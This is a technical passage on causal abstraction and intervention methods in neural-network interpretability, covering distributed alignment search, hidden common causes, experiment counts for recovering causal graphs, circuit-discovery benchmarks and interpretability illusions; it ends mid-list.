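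There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so swapping E₁ alone gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping E₂ alone gives the same number. Swapping both from separate sources gives another 81³ = 531,441. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, the units that stand for a variable are usually unknown, and there may be no set of whole units that corresponds to it. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that rotates two binary inputs, p and q, by 20 degrees and stores the result in two units, so each unit depends on both inputs. The network then undoes the rotation and outputs 1 if p + q = 2, which means both inputs are 1.

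Suppose the base input is p = 1, q = 0 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Taking q from the source should change the answer from 0 to 1. But swapping only the first unit makes the sum about 1.44, and swapping only the second makes it about 1.56, so the answer stays 0. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the q coordinate, and rotates back, the sum is 2 and the answer is 1.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns such a rotation while keeping the network's weights fixed. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the method rotates the activations, swaps some of the coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the high-level model's output for the same swap. On two tasks,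 the learned alignments were at least as good as the best whole-unit alignment found by brute-force search, and some reached 100% accuracy.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this a "what-then-where" strategy because the researcher proposes an algorithm first and then looks for it in the activations. The search can therefore provide evidence for or against that algorithm but cannot produce a new one.

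In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied a version of the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, which researchers previously had to fix in advance. Each prompt contained a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

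They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy across the layers and token positions they tried, and the approximate accuracy with a random rotation.

| High-level model | Intermediate variables | Highest accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
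| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary models did far better than the other two, and about as well as one could expect given that all four models always answer correctly and Alpaca doesn't. The accuracy can still exceed 85% when a swap happens to correct one of Alpaca's mistakes.

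A rotation of Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional activations has 16.8 million parameters, so it could find matching behaviour by chance. Wu and colleagues checked this by running the method on a randomly initialised network of the same size, which could not do the task. The method still reached up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Compared with 69%, the 0.70 and 0.72 in the table look unimpressive.

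Changing the prompts reduced the accuracy of the random network's alignments to 0%, but not that of Alpaca's. An alignment learned on the range $5.49 to $8.49 had an accuracy of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy was 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". So Alpaca very probably represents whether the amount is above the lower bound. In the main comparison, though, even the best high-level model left a tenth of the swaps unexplained, and the experiments tested only the algorithms that the researchers had proposed.

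### Dropping and merging variables

An abstraction is useful because it leaves things out, and what it leaves out determines whether it hides a common cause. Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment breaks down into three operations: marginalisation, variable merge and value merge. Their example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂:

- D₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- D₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
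- S = x₁ + x₂
- M = ½(D₁ + D₂ + S)

At most one of D₁ and D₂ is positive, and it equals the gap between the two numbers. Adding this gap to the sum of the two numbers and halving the result gives M, which is therefore the larger number.

**Marginalisation** drops a variable and connects its parents directly to its children. Dropping S gives M = ½(D₁ + D₂ + x₁ + x₂). S affects only M, so dropping it doesn't hide a common cause, whereas dropping x₁ would, because x₁ affects D₁, D₂ and S.

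**Variable merge** combines several variables into one, here replacing D₁ and D₂ with a single variable D whose value is the pair (D₁, D₂). Merging loses no information, so it can't hide a common cause, and it may even remove confounding from one that is already hidden. In the running example, merging X and K means that u reaches Y only through the merged variable, so the merged variable and Y are causally sufficient without u. However, the merged variable mixes two quantities, which makes it harder to interpret.

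Merging can also produce a cycle. Merging u with Y but keeping X separate makes X both an effect and a cause of the merged variable. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) rules out such merges in its definition.

**Value merge** treats several values of a variable as one. In the example, it reduces D to a single bit, which is 1 if D₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. M now returns x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0. This gives the right answer for every input, and Geiger and colleagues describe the result as a constructive abstraction of the original network.

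But it fails almost every swap of D. Let the base input be (1, 2) and the source (6, 1). In the source run D = (5, 0), so after the swap the network returns ½(5 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 4. In the high-level model the bit becomes 1, so the output is x₁ = 1. The two outputs agree only when the base and source inputs have the same value of x₁ − x₂. The bit records which number is larger but not by how much, and the network uses both.

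### When a hidden common cause lowers accuracy

An omitted variable lowers accuracy if it can influence the output without going through the modelled variables. In the running example with β = γ = 1, a high-level model that predicts that Y has the same sign as X is right 83% of the time on ordinary inputs, but only 75% of the time when X comes from an independent source input. On ordinary inputs, u tends to push X and K in the same direction, which makes X a better predictor of Y. The swap removes this correlation between X and K.

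If γ = 0, the only unmodelled influence on Y is b, which is unrelated to X. The prediction is then right about 80% of the time on ordinary inputs and on swaps. Low accuracy alone therefore isn't a sign of a hidden common cause, because unrelated influences lower it too. A large gap between ordinary and swap accuracy is more informative, because it can indicate a hidden common cause or, as with the two numbers above, a value merge that discarded something the network uses.

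Researchers can also measure how much of an effect bypasses a variable. In this section's first example, replacing the whole base input with the source input left Y at 2, while swapping X alone reduced it to 1. The rest of the network therefore contributed +1, which cancelled the effect of X. That +1 is the sum of −2 through K and +3 through B, which swapping X can't separate. Geiger and colleagues treat this kind of comparison, known as mediation analysis, as a special case of causal abstraction. If the modelled variable carries the whole effect, swapping it alone gives the same output as replacing the whole input.

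A hidden common cause doesn't affect accuracy if it influences the output only through the modelled variables. The two-boundary model of Alpaca has one variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound and another for whether it is below the upper bound. An amount can't be both too low and too high, so the two variables are never both false. They are therefore dependent, although neither affects the other. The amount and the bounds are their common causes.

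Wu and colleagues include the amount and the bounds as inputs to the high-level model. A graph of only the two variables and the answer would not be causally sufficient, but it would predict the same answer as their model after every swap, so its accuracy would also be 0.86.

### Merged values with different effects

Merging values is safe under Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition. The condition requires that two low-level settings that translate to the same high-level value also have the same effects on the other high-level variables. In one of their examples, a food scientist merges a dish's carbohydrates, fat and protein into its calories. This satisfies the condition if dishes with equal calories have the same effect on body mass index. Reducing D to one bit violates the condition, because (5, 0) and (1, 0) both translate to 1 but lead to different outputs.

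Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, study what to do when the condition fails. They expect this to be common, since reducing the dimension of data discards information, some of which usually matters later. In their main example, two insurance companies offer two cheap plans and one expensive plan. One cheap plan leads to approval of a claim with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. A data scientist merges the two into one value, "cheap", and asks how setting the plan to cheap would affect approval. The effect is not uniquely defined, because it depends on which cheap plan the customer gets.

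They resolve this by treating "set the plan to cheap" as a random choice between the two cheap plans, in the proportions the customer's company uses. In the first company, 80% of customers on cheap plans get the good one, so their probability of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company has the opposite proportions, so the probability is 0.26. In the original model, the company affects approval only through the plan. After the merge, it also affects approval when the plan is held fixed, so the graph needs an arrow from company to approval.

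Xia and Bareinboim generalise this into three rules for a variable V whose merged values have different effects:

- If P → V → C, add an arrow from P to C.
- If P and V share a hidden common cause and V → C, add two-headed arrows between P and C and between V and C.
- If V affects both C₁ and C₂, add a two-headed arrow between C₁ and C₂.

Under the last rule, a variable can be in the graph and still leave a hidden common cause, because the discarded part of V affects both C₁ and C₂ and no node records it. The coarse record C in the earlier example had this problem because it kept the wrong one of U's two bits. The paper also proves that a graph with these additions captures all the constraints on the high-level variables, but only for variables with finitely many values.

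An interchange intervention would give a different answer in the insurance example, because it would copy the plan of another customer with a cheap plan. If both companies have equally many customers, half of all cheap plans are the good one. The probability of approval after a random swap would then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either company's customers, and the averages would not show the new arrow. So when a merge violates the invariance condition, the "effect" of the merged variable depends on how researchers choose the source inputs, and they should report their method.

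### What perfect accuracy leaves open

Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory because neural networks are deterministic. Interchange intervention accuracy uses a probability distribution only to set how often each swap is tested. An exact abstraction correctly predicts the result of every swap, so its accuracy is 100% under any such distribution. The theory therefore does not assume or test the causal Markov condition, and we cannot infer from a perfect score which variables screen off which others in recorded data.

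Hierarchical equality shows this. E₁ and E₂ are independent when inputs are sampled uniformly from all 81, but always equal when inputs are sampled only from the 45 whose answer is True. The network is the same in both cases, and the algorithm passes every swap. Its perfect accuracy is compatible with any amount of dependence between E₁ and E₂, because that dependence comes from how the inputs were chosen.

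Outside interpretability, *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) makes a similar point with a model of smoking and cancer. One abstraction of the model predicts the effects of interventions with zero error but loses much of the information about the original distribution. It can therefore give the wrong answer to an observational question, such as how likely a patient with cancer is to be a smoker. The paper also gets zero error by collapsing the whole model into a single variable, which is an early example of the problem with trivial alignments.

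A graph with perfect accuracy can also contain a wrong arrow. Suppose three units P, Q and R all copy an input x, and the output is P + Q − R. A researcher overlooks R and proposes the chain P → Q → output, in which Q copies P and the output copies Q. Without interventions, the network and the chain both return x.

Now the researcher replaces the value of P with x′, taken from a source input. The network returns x′ + x − x = x′. The chain also returns x′, because in the chain Q copies the new value of P. Swapping Q alone also gives x′ in both cases. The chain therefore has 100% accuracy when only one variable is swapped, even though the network has no arrow from P to Q and the two are equal only because both copy x.

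Two further tests would expose the mistake. The researcher could swap P and then read Q, which would still equal x. Or they could swap both units at once, setting P to x′ from one source and Q to x″ from another. The network would return x′ + x″ − x, whereas the chain predicts x″. The definition of constructive abstraction rules out this chain because it requires every high-level variable to match, but an accuracy score based on single swaps and final outputs does not rule it out. Wu and colleagues claim only that an accuracy of 100% would identify "a correct causal structure", which may not be the only correct one. The example with three copies of x suggests that even this claim is too strong if the researcher swaps only one variable at a time.

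## Recovering the graph from interventions

Swapping X measures its effect on Y, but a graph of several variables needs more than one kind of experiment. To see what each kind contributes, add an output to the running example:

- Output: Z = δX + εY

X affects Z directly with strength δ and through Y with strength εβ, so its total effect on Z is δ + εβ. Let β = −0.5, γ = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 2, and suppose the researcher models X, Y and Z but not u or K.

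Recordings of this network are misleading. In terms of the inputs, Y = 0.5u − 0.5a + b and Z = 2u + 2b. X and Y are independent even though X affects Y, because of the same kind of cancellation as before. X and Z have a correlation of 0.5, but overwriting X does not change Z.

### Which experiment reveals which arrow

The simplest experiment overwrites one variable and lets the rest of the network recompute. Every variable that changes is downstream of it. Hidden common causes do not distort the result, because overwriting X cuts the arrow from u. Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim (2017), in *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables*, prove a general version in which the researcher gives random values to a whole set of variables. A variable in the set and a variable outside it are then statistically dependent only if the first is upstream of the second. The converse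 holds if faithfulness holds after the intervention, which rules out routes that cancel. The example violates this assumption because X affects Z by two routes that cancel, so Z doesn't change when X is overwritten.

To separate direct arrows from indirect ones, the researcher overwrites X while holding Y at its base value. Z then rises by δ for each unit increase in X. In a larger graph, the researcher overwrites X and holds every other modelled variable fixed except the one they are reading. Omitted units such as K should be free to recompute, because an arrow in a latent projection may represent a path through them.

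| Experiment | Change in X | Change in Y | Change in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise X by 1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Raise X by 1, hold Y | +1 | held | +1 |
| Raise Y by 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Raise Z by 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

These results imply arrows from X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z, which is correct. But they would be the same for any value of γ, so we can't learn anything about u from them.

### Seeing versus doing

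A hidden common cause of two variables is fairly easy to find when there is no arrow between them. The researcher sets all the modelled parents of both variables to constants and checks whether the two still vary together. With β = 0, X and Y have no modelled parents, so their correlation of 0.5 shows that they share the hidden cause u.

This does not work when X affects Y, because the two would usually vary together anyway. Overwriting Y would remove the arrow from X, but also the influence of u on Y. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) points out that conditional independence tests alone generally cannot detect a two-headed arrow beside an ordinary one.

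Kocaoglu and colleagues instead use a do-see test, which compares the distribution of Y on inputs where X happens to equal x with its distribution when they set X to x. If X affects Y and the two share no hidden common cause, the distributions are the same. In the running example, the slope of Y on X is β + γ/2 = 0 in recordings and β = −0.5 under intervention, and the gap of γ/2 comes entirely from u.

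After finding β through swaps, the researcher can also measure the strength of the hidden influence by subtracting βX from every recorded value of Y. This leaves γu + b, whose covariance with X is γ. The covariance does not identify the common cause, because it would still be 1 if two hidden copies of u each fed Y with strength 0.5.

In a graph with more variables, the comparison can falsely indicate a hidden common cause. The slope of Z on X is 1 in recordings but 0 under intervention, although u reaches Z only through X and Y, which are both in the graph. If the researcher sets Y to a constant in both halves of the test, both slopes are 1. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that, except in what they call pathological cases, the test is correct when the researcher sets all the other modelled parents of both variables.

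Suppose X = u + a and Y = βX + (u − a) + b, where u and a are independent standard normal variables. Both u and a are common causes of X and Y, but u + a and u − a are independent. Y therefore has the same distribution whether we observe X = x or set X to x, and no experiment on X and Y alone can distinguish this network from one without a common cause.

In a neural network, the researcher can avoid this problem by intervening on the inputs. They change the input u and observe that X changes, then repeat the intervention with X held at its old value. If Y still changes, u affects it by a route that bypasses X, so u is a common cause of X and Y. In a language model, the researcher can change one word of the prompt while holding the other modelled variables fixed. This test would probably find a common cause for most pairs of components, so how much Y changes is more informative than whether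 it changes. The test detects only the common causes that the researcher thinks to vary.

The "see" half of the do-see test needs many more runs than the "do" half. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) explains that detecting hidden common causes takes more samples than finding out what is upstream of what, because it requires accurate estimates of conditional effects. In the running example, one swap is enough to find β. The recorded slope has a standard error of about 0.87/√n with n prompts, so a hundred prompts are plenty to detect a gap of 0.5. If γ were 0.05, the gap would be 0.025, and it would take about 3,200 prompts for the gap to exceed two standard errors.

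### How many experiments a graph needs

Several theorems give the number of experiments needed to recover a graph of N variables. The classic result, first presented in 2005, assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, consider what each experiment reveals about a pair of variables:

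- If it randomises exactly one of them, it shows whether that one affects the other.
- If it randomises neither, it shows whether there is an arrow between them, but in general not which way the arrow points.
- If it randomises both, it shows nothing about the pair.

A researcher who randomises one variable at a time needs at most N − 1 experiments to recover the causal graph of N variables. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables, ⌊log₂(N)⌋ + 1 experiments are enough, and the worst case requires that many. For 100 variables, that is seven experiments. The proof assumes that there is no feedback or sample selection bias, and that the independencies in the data match the graph exactly.

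If an experiment intervenes on neither of two variables, a hidden common cause could explain any association between them, so the data don't reveal whether one causes the other. The researcher therefore needs, for every ordered pair of variables, an experiment that overwrites the first but not the second. *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013) reports that this condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering the arrows of a linear model, even if the model has feedback and violates faithfulness.

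To meet the condition efficiently, the researcher gives each variable a list of experiments, with no list contained in another. Four experiments are enough for six variables, since there are six ways to choose two experiments out of four. For 100 variables the minimum is nine, only two more than would be needed without hidden common causes. In a network, the researcher already knows that later layers don't affect earlier ones, so they only need to test half of the ordered pairs, which reduces the nine experiments to seven.

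Linearity also makes it unnecessary to hold Y fixed in the running example. Overwriting X, Y and Z one at a time gives β = −0.5, ε = 2 and a total effect of X on Z of 0. This total effect equals δ + εβ, so the direct effect δ is 1, even though the two routes from X to Z cancel.

Transformers are not linear, so the results of Kocaoglu and colleagues are more relevant. Their method first recovers the upstream relations with at most 2⌈log₂ N⌉ experiments, then the direct arrows, and finally the hidden common causes. For pairs with an arrow between them, the last step uses do-see tests, which take at most 4d² experiments, where d is the largest number of arrows at any one variable. This greatly reduces the number of experiments if the graph is sparse.

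The computation graph of a transformer is dense. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, and each head can affect every head in later layers and be affected by every head in earlier layers through the residual stream. So d = 132, and the bound is 69,696 experiments. Doing two experiments for each of the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers would take only 19,008. The bound helps only if the researcher can first establish that most of the arrows between heads are too weak to matter.

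The other assumptions may also fail. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) shows that with both selection and hidden common causes, single-variable experiments on all N variables are enough, but N − 1 sometimes are not. Selection is common in interpretability, where researchers often discard prompts that a model answers incorrectly. Xu and Zhang allow for feedback loops and limit how many variables each experiment overwrites. Their method finds every hidden common cause except those between variables that directly affect each other. Two units cannot directly affect each other in a single pass through a network, so this exception does not apply there.

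Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, study interventions that alter a variable's mechanism without cutting its incoming arrows, when the researcher doesn't know which variables changed. Suppose X affects Y, the two share a hidden cause, and the intervention altered X. The same data could arise if Y affected X and the intervention altered both, so the method returns a class of graphs, not a single one. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a researcher overwrites a chosen unit, because the target is known, but it may well arise when a researcher compares a model before and after fine-tuning.

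| Work | Hidden common causes | Other main assumptions | Result for N variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eberhardt and colleagues | No | No feedback or selection; faithfulness | N − 1 single-variable experiments, or log₂(N) + 1 with any number of variables at once |
| Hyttinen and colleagues | Yes | Linearity | Slightly more than log₂(N); nine for N = 100 |
| Kocaoglu and colleagues | Yes | No feedback; faithfulness after each intervention | On the order of d log²(N) + d² log(N) |
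| Jaber and colleagues | Yes | Unknown targets | A class of graphs, with no number of experiments |

A neural network meets the assumptions about control better than almost any other system, because researchers can overwrite any set of units exactly and there is no feedback within a forward pass. But linearity fails, faithfulness is doubtful, and researchers have a finite sample of prompts rather than a perfect independence test. In the theorems, an experiment also randomises a variable over its whole range, whereas a swap tries one value on one input, so seven or nine experiments may require many thousands of swaps.

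### Path patching and automated circuit discovery

Activation patching corresponds to overwriting one variable and letting the rest recompute. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues (2023) used to study GPT-2 small, corresponds roughly to holding the other variables. Their task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test whether one head affects the output through a particular later head, the researcher takes three steps:

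1. Run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the base prompt with the earlier head set to its source value and all other heads held at their base values. Save the value that the later head would take if it were free to respond.
3. Run the base prompt again with only the later head set to this saved value, and measure the change in the output.

The second step isolates the arrow between the two heads, and the third measures whether it matters for the behaviour.

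Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with a graph of all the network's components and works backwards from the output. It replaces the value passing along each edge with the corresponding value from a source prompt. If the output distribution changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge and keeps the replacement while it tests the other edges. The surviving edges form the circuit.

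Neither method compares observational with interventional data, so neither can add a two-headed arrow. This doesn't matter while the graph still contains the input and every component, but deleting edges can create a hidden common cause. Suppose that in the running example the base and source inputs always differ in a but never in u. K then has the same value in both runs, so replacing it changes nothing, and ACDC deletes the route from u through K to Y. The remaining graph correctly predicts the effect of changing a, but if u varies across base prompts, it is a hidden common cause of X and Y in recordings from those prompts.

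The example is realistic because researchers usually choose source prompts that differ from the base by only a word or two, to isolate one behaviour. The search cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. The methods also test edges mostly one at a time, starting from the activations of an ordinary prompt, and score them by their effect on the final output.

### Tests against known circuits

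Nobody knows the true circuits of an ordinary language model, so it is hard to check which edges a method gets right. Gupta and colleagues (2024) created InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to implement known circuits. Their training method uses interchange interventions to align the network with a chosen causal model and discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output.

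Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on the task with Mary and John for *MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark. They report the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

They also tested four ordinary language models, and measured how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. They kept the circuit's edges, replaced everything else with activations from another prompt, and compared the circuit's preference between two answers with the full model's. They did this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and reported the average gap, where zero is best. The table gives both measures for the task with Mary and John.

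| Method | How it scores edges | Known circuit (higher is better) | Gap, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Gap, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge activation patching | Patches each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates each patch from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same with integrated gradients over activations | Combines gradients from several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
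| Uniform gradient sampling | Learns which edges to keep together | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | Compares vectors, with no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | None | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Edge activation patching, which measures the effect of each edge exactly, did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also note that testing edges separately may not predict the effect of changing many together. Uniform gradient sampling considers many edges at once, but it was not the best method either.

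A small gap in behaviour is weak evidence that the edges are correct, because the methods ranked differently on the two measures. On the known circuit, edge attribution patching scored 0.78 with average activations and 0.73 with activations from a source prompt. But on GPT-2 small, the averages gave a gap of 0.29, about ten times the 0.03 from source prompts. Information flow routes, a non-causal method, scored 0.71 on the known circuit, the same as the variant of attribution patching that did best overall on the language models.

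These results call for some caution because only one network had a known circuit. Networks like those in InterpBench are also a favourable test case, because if training has suppressed the influence of everything outside the circuit, there are few paths outside it through which a hidden common cause could affect the output.

The benchmark's other half tests whether methods can find a high-level variable, such as whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. If the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search was the best method overall, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual units. But even at its best layer, distributed alignment search was only 65% accurate for the carry in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. These scores could mean either that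 the search failed or that the models do not carry ones in the way the addition algorithm assumes.

### Failures that need no hidden common cause

Interventions can miss true arrows even in a graph that includes every common cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. The earlier toy network, whose output is 1 if either of two copies of the input is 1, is a simple example. When the input is 1, silencing just one copy doesn't change the output, so separate tests suggest that neither copy affects the output, even if the graph includes the input as their common cause.

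The arrows do exist, because a copy counts as a parent if changing it alters the output under some setting of the other copy. The test fails because it uses the wrong setting. If the researcher starts from an input of 0 and sets one copy to 1, the output changes. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by silencing active components and activating inactive ones. If the output required both copies to be 1, silencing either one when both are active would change the output, but activating just one when both are inactive would not.

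The more general solution is to intervene on sets of components, but the number of possible interventions grows quickly with the size of the sets. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. It is also unclear how often intervening on sets is necessary. Redundancy is common in neural networks, but Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

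Effects may also fail to be transitive. Mueller's example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not cause him to survive. In the running example, X affects Y and Y affects Z, but X has no total effect on Z. This would also be true with γ = 0, since the total effect, δ + εβ, does not depend on γ.

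So even if every edge in a circuit is correct, the first component may not affect the last. Inferring that it does is safer if everything passes through an intermediate bottleneck, such as the complete residual stream after a layer, but that stream is too large to interpret. Mueller advises researchers to read each edge as a local relation and to assume nothing about components not connected by an edge.

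Many circuit methods drop any component that has little effect on the output. Mueller examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. It contained a feature in the fourth layer that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained how the model computes this feature. When he repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the output, he found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

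The second search also found features of doubtful relevance, such as one for numbers in citations, and keeping every local cause would make the graph unreadable. But omitting early features can also violate causal sufficiency. For example, if a feature that detects numbers affects two components in the circuit, dropping it creates a hidden common cause.

A network may also respond to an intervention in a way that hides the intervention's effect. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of their model, a later one often compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the most likely token, also contributed by reducing it less after the ablation. The model's training did not use dropout, which randomly disables units and might have explained such redundancy.

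The running example compensates in the same way. Raising X by 1 adds 1 to Z directly, but it also lowers Y, which subtracts 1 from Z. A researcher who looks only at the total effect would conclude that X is irrelevant to Z. Holding Y fixed reveals the direct effect, and the difference between the direct and total effects is the amount of compensation.

Mueller calls this behaviour preemption, where a backup becomes active only after the main cause fails. He argues that researchers using ordinary ablations find the main component but miss the backup, which they can find by ablating the main component first and then testing the others. This works only if the backup compensates incompletely, because otherwise ablating the main component would not change the output and they would miss both.

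In practice, the compensation seems incomplete. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text like the models' training data. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's output can make the stream smaller, so the normalisation amplifies whatever remains. This part of the repair requires no backup component, so a researcher who looks only for heads that take over will miss it.

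## Interventions that move the hidden cause or break its natural correlations

So far, swapping X has changed only X, as it does when X is a single unit. But researchers often look for a variable in a direction or subspace of activation space, and swapping a subspace may also change part of K, the unit that carries the hidden common cause u to Y. If the swap doesn't change K, it can give X and K a combination of values that few inputs would produce. In the running example, reducing one problem makes the other worse.

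### The leak calculation

Suppose the network stores K as ten identical units, and Y depends on their average. A researcher swaps a subspace that contains X and, by mistake, three of the ten copies. This sets X to its source value and moves the average of the copies by 0.3 of the difference between source and base. Call this fraction λ, and mark source values with a prime. Y then changes by

β(X′ − X) + λγ(K′ − K).

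The researcher attributes the whole change to X and regresses it on X′ − X. Over independently drawn pairs of inputs, X′ − X has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with K′ − K, so the estimated slope is β + λγ/2. With no leak (λ = 0), the slope is β, which is correct. With a full leak (λ = 1), it is β + γ/2, the same confounded slope that the researcher could have got from recordings without intervening.

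With no leak, the estimate is correct but the activations are unusual. In recordings, X − K equals a, which has variance 1. After a swap, X comes from one input and K largely from another, so X − K has variance 1 + 2(1 − λ)². The table shows both problems for β = 0 and γ = 1.

| Leak λ | Estimated slope (true value 0) | Variance of X − K | Share of runs with a gap above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 8.3% |
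| 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.98 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.27%, as in recordings |

The wide gaps don't distort the measured effect here, because Y is a weighted sum and its response to X doesn't depend on K. But a unit that is active only when X exceeds K by more than 3 would be active on 0.13% of ordinary inputs and in 4.2% of clean swaps, about 31 times as often. If that unit also fed Y, part of the measured effect would come from a mechanism that is rarely active on ordinary inputs.

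### A direction that the network does not use

A learned direction can also leak when K is the same in both runs. Let β = 0 and γ = 1 again, and suppose each source input differs from its base input only in a, so u is the same in both. Swapping X alone has no effect on Y, and neither does swapping X and K together, since K′ = K.

Now the researcher swaps along the diagonal, halfway between the X and K axes. The source and base differ by (a′ − a, 0), and projecting this difference onto the diagonal moves X and K by (a′ − a)/2 each. Y therefore also changes by (a′ − a)/2, so it appears to respond to X with a slope of 0.5, although X does not affect Y.

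Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It combines two directions:

- A **causally disconnected** direction has no effect on the output, whatever its value. To produce the illusion, it must differ between the two prompts.
- A **dormant** direction hardly affects the output when its values come from natural prompts, but it can do so when set to other values.

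In the running example, X is disconnected, and K is dormant on the chosen pairs because those pairs hold the hidden common cause fixed. A swap along the sum of the X and K directions uses the variation along X to move the activation along K.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. Some attention heads detect whether the repeated name came first or second and write this position signal to the residual stream at the last token. Later heads use the signal to choose which name to copy. The researchers swapped activations between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt beginning "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary". If a swap transfers only the position signal, the later heads should copy the wrong name, "John".

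They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the hidden activations of that layer's MLP, which seems to contribute almost nothing to the task. The table gives the average fractional decrease in the log odds of "Mary" over "John" and the share of predictions that flipped. For the decrease, 0% means no effect, and a value above 100% suggests that the model usually prefers "John".

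| What the researchers swapped | Decrease in log odds | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

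Swapping activations along the learned MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for "Mary", whereas swapping all of the MLP's hidden activations slightly strengthened that preference. A matrix maps the 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. Most of the learned direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed its component in those dimensions. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Such a direction seems unlikely to reveal anything the MLP had learned.

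The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They trained a direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, so that swapping the activation along it would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. These swaps often worked, but the effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, and swapping the entire MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that each swap corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's weights, which may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them.

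Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's input includes the stream, so its hidden activations vary with whatever the components communicate. Its output matrix can also write in the direction that the later component uses. They present this as an informal argument, not a proof. They recommend searching in the residual stream and testing a learned direction by more than its effect on the output. Their own tests include:

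- removing the disconnected part and repeating the swap;
- swapping the whole component;
- comparing how much natural activations vary along the disconnected part and along the rest;
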